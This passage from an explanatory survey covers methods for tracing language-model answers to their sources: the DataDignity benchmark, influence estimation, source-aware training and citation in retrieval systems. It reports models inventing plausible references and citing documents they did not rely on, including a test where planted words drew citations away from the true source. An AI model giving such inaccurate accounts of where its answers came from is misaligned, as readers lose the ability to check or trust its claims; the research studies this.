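A program that searches by meaning handles rewording better, but it may return a document on the right subject that lacks the answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests for this using 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles that language models wrote about things that don't exist. The test also includes paraphrases, new articles built around the same facts, and "anti-documents", which keep the topic and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed for an answer.

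The researchers trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion weights, on this text and asked them five short questions about each article. An attribution method received a model's response, and optionally the question, and ranked the candidate documents. Its score was

Recall@10 = responses with a valid source in the top ten / all responses

The original article, a paraphrase of it, and a new article with the same facts all counted as valid sources, but anti-documents did not. The researchers also disguised the questions to make the task harder, for example by surrounding them with filler.

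| Form of the question | Best of 11 search methods (%) | DataDignity's trained ranker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Words swapped according to a key | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The ranker was trained on responses about 80 percent of the articles, each labeled with its source, and tested on the rest. Its advantage is convincing because it was compared with the best search method for each model and form of question. But real training text has billions of documents instead of a few thousand, and developers seldom have a large set of answers with known sources to train a ranker on. Even in this smaller test, the ranker failed on more than four in five indirect questions.

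Li and colleagues describe a high rank as "evidence of source support within the candidate corpus, not a definitive causal claim". Their scoring couldn't establish cause, because a method that returned the original article would have received full credit even if the model had learned the fact from the paraphrase.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimation tries to identify causes. It takes the trained model, a question with its answer, and a training document, and estimates how much the penalty on the answer would have risen if the developers had left that document out. Retraining the model without each document in turn would answer this more directly, but it would cost far too much. The usual estimate is

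I(d, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d and g_q are the gradients of the document and the answer, as in the earlier gradient-alignment formula. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for the penalty being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the penalty, which it rarely does. H is also too large to compute for a language model, so practical methods approximate it.

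In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied their version of the influence method to a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. They compared it with BM25 on factual questions. To measure cause, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage that a method had picked, and checked how much more probable the right answer became. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that raised the answer's probability. This is good evidence that the passages that support an answer are often not the ones that cause the model to give it, although one extra step at the end of training may not reproduce a passage's original effect. In larger models trained on more text, there was more overlap between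 the passages that influenced the answer and those that stated the fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues' results suggest that the other influential passages often mention only part of a fact. At best, 35 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts. With one method, 66 percent of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one part, and some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Many of these may be real causes of the model's answer, because training on many mentions of a city makes a model more likely to give that city as an answer. But they don't help a reader check whether the answer is true.

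Repetition makes it harder even to define what caused an answer. If 50 pages state a fact, no single page seems to matter much, because leaving it out changes almost nothing, yet leaving out all 50 might erase the fact. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of pages, as it roughly did in the experiment by Gaber and colleagues. Going from 50 pages to 49 then loses ln(50/49) / ln(50), or about 0.5 percent, of what the model gained between the first page and the fiftieth.

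The estimates also become less accurate as more documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. As that number rose from one to 50, the share of the right documents that the method TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Models recall frequently stated facts best, so these methods may be least accurate for the facts a model knows well.

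Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to two features of the calculation. A document's score averages over all its tokens, though only a few of them state the fact. The ordinary penalty also has a small gradient wherever the model is already confident:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the word that states the fact hardly counts. Dropping this factor and using only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. On an existing benchmark, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. For TRAK, accuracy then fell by 8 percent with the factor and 40 percent without it, so dropping the factor made the method much better at finding documents that mattered.

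Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work backwards from a model's answer. They adjust the model towards and away from that answer, then measure how its penalty on each training text changes. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken estimates could lead to unfair blame or payments. For example, a newspaper shouldn't be blamed for a model's false statement just because its page ranked third among the likely sources.

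### Training a model to cite

Search and influence methods work on a finished model. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with methods that add markers before or during training, which allow more explicit attribution but require changing the training process.

Unless a model has special training, which works it names depends heavily on how famous they are. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) reports that the researcher Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for the bibliographic details of computer-science papers. The model reproduced the details almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations, but mostly invented plausible ones for papers with fewer than about 90.

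In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues were the first to train a model to cite the documents its stored knowledge came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from the surnames of the people in it. In one document, identified as "bro-goo-aus-joh", Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. When asked where Johnston works, the model should give the company's name and then that identifier.

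The training had two stages. The model, which had 1.1 billion weights, first learned to predict the documents with their identifiers inserted. Unlike the source labels that speed up learning, the identifiers were part of what the model had to predict. It then practised answering questions and citing documents, using only half of the collection. This second stage maximised

log P(r | z) + log P(c | r, z)

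where z is the question, r the answer and c the identifier. The researchers tested the model on the other half.

When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3 percent of its correct answers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of the document, the model did poorly unless it recited the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

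*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on real documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each passage barely worked. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4 percent of the citations from a model with 7 billion weights were correct. The researchers then generated extra training examples that asked the model for facts from a named document, or for the documents behind a set of facts. This raised the figure to 32.6 percent, but the added examples contained about seven times as much text as the original documents.

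GPT-4.1 answered the same science questions far better but cited none of the right papers. Its citation score was also 0 on questions about web pages, but that comparison is unfair. Where a page lacked a usable title, a language model generated one, and GPT-4.1 had no access to these titles.

A correct citation from such a model doesn't always identify what produced the answer. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment it did, because each invented fact came from only one document. But Huang and colleagues' model had learned some of the Wikipedia facts before the extra training, so the article it cites may not be where it learned them. The training formula doesn't rule this out, because it rewards the model for predicting an identifier that fits the question and answer, regardless of where the answer came from.

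Both research groups allowed their models to output only identifiers that exist. This prevents invented references, but a model can still attach a real title to a claim that isn't in the document.

### Citations in retrieval systems

Retrieval, the preferred method in the University of Virginia's protocol, lets a reader open the cited document and check it. But the document may support the sentence even if the model didn't use it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the sentence and faithful if the model relied on it. A model may answer from stored knowledge and then attach a plausible citation, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also notes.

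Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model's citations by planting words in the documents it was given. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

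The citation moved to the planted passage in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on questions based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful, but the test measures how often planted words can attract a citation, which may differ from how often ordinary citations are wrong. The test does show that some citations depend more on matching words than on meaning.

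They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding only correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. This is unsurprising, because the training did not reward faithful citation. All four models had only 7 billion weights, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

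Developers can test whether a document caused an answer much more easily when the model retrieved the document than when it was trained on it. They can remove a retrieved document from the prompt and ask again within seconds. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that document, even if the answer cited it.

### Inspecting, contesting and correcting a source

Readers at the UK National Archives could inspect and question the forged wartime letters, which the archive then separated from its records. By this standard, a user of an AI system should be able to inspect the source of an answer, contest it and have the mistake corrected.

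| Method | Inspect | Contest | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training text | Yes, if the text is available | Anyone can check the match and dispute what the passage means | Only by changing the model |
| Influence estimation | Yes, if the text is available | Difficult, since it takes the weights, computing power and often retraining | Only by changing the model |
| Training to cite | Only if the reader can obtain the named document | A reader can show that it doesn't support the answer, but not easily that another document caused it | Only by changing the model |
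| Retrieval | Yes, if the reader can open the document | A reader can dispute its support, and the developer can rerun the question without it | Replace or label the document |

Correction is the hardest part for knowledge stored in a model. Hohensinner and colleagues report that nobody has a general way to erase wrongly learned data from a trained model. Developers can leave a bad document out of the next training run, but in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, most of the known facts survived after the sentences stating them were removed. In a retrieval system, Aldham could replace its notice and the next answer could use the new version, though a model might still repeat what it learned in training.

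Outsiders can seldom use the methods for stored knowledge, because those methods require the training text. Hohensinner and colleagues note that the major developers keep their data secret for commercial reasons, and that tracing knowledge through a model requires both the weights and the sources. The summaries the EU requires don't help, since they list web domains instead of documents. OLMoTrace, however, can search all the text its models learned from, because the Allen Institute published it.

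A company could run the same search on its own model and show users only the matching passages. This would keep most of its data private and limit the risk, also mentioned by Liu and colleagues, of tracing tools exposing personal information and copyrighted text. But users would have to trust the company to search all its training text, including any that it had a legal reason to hide.
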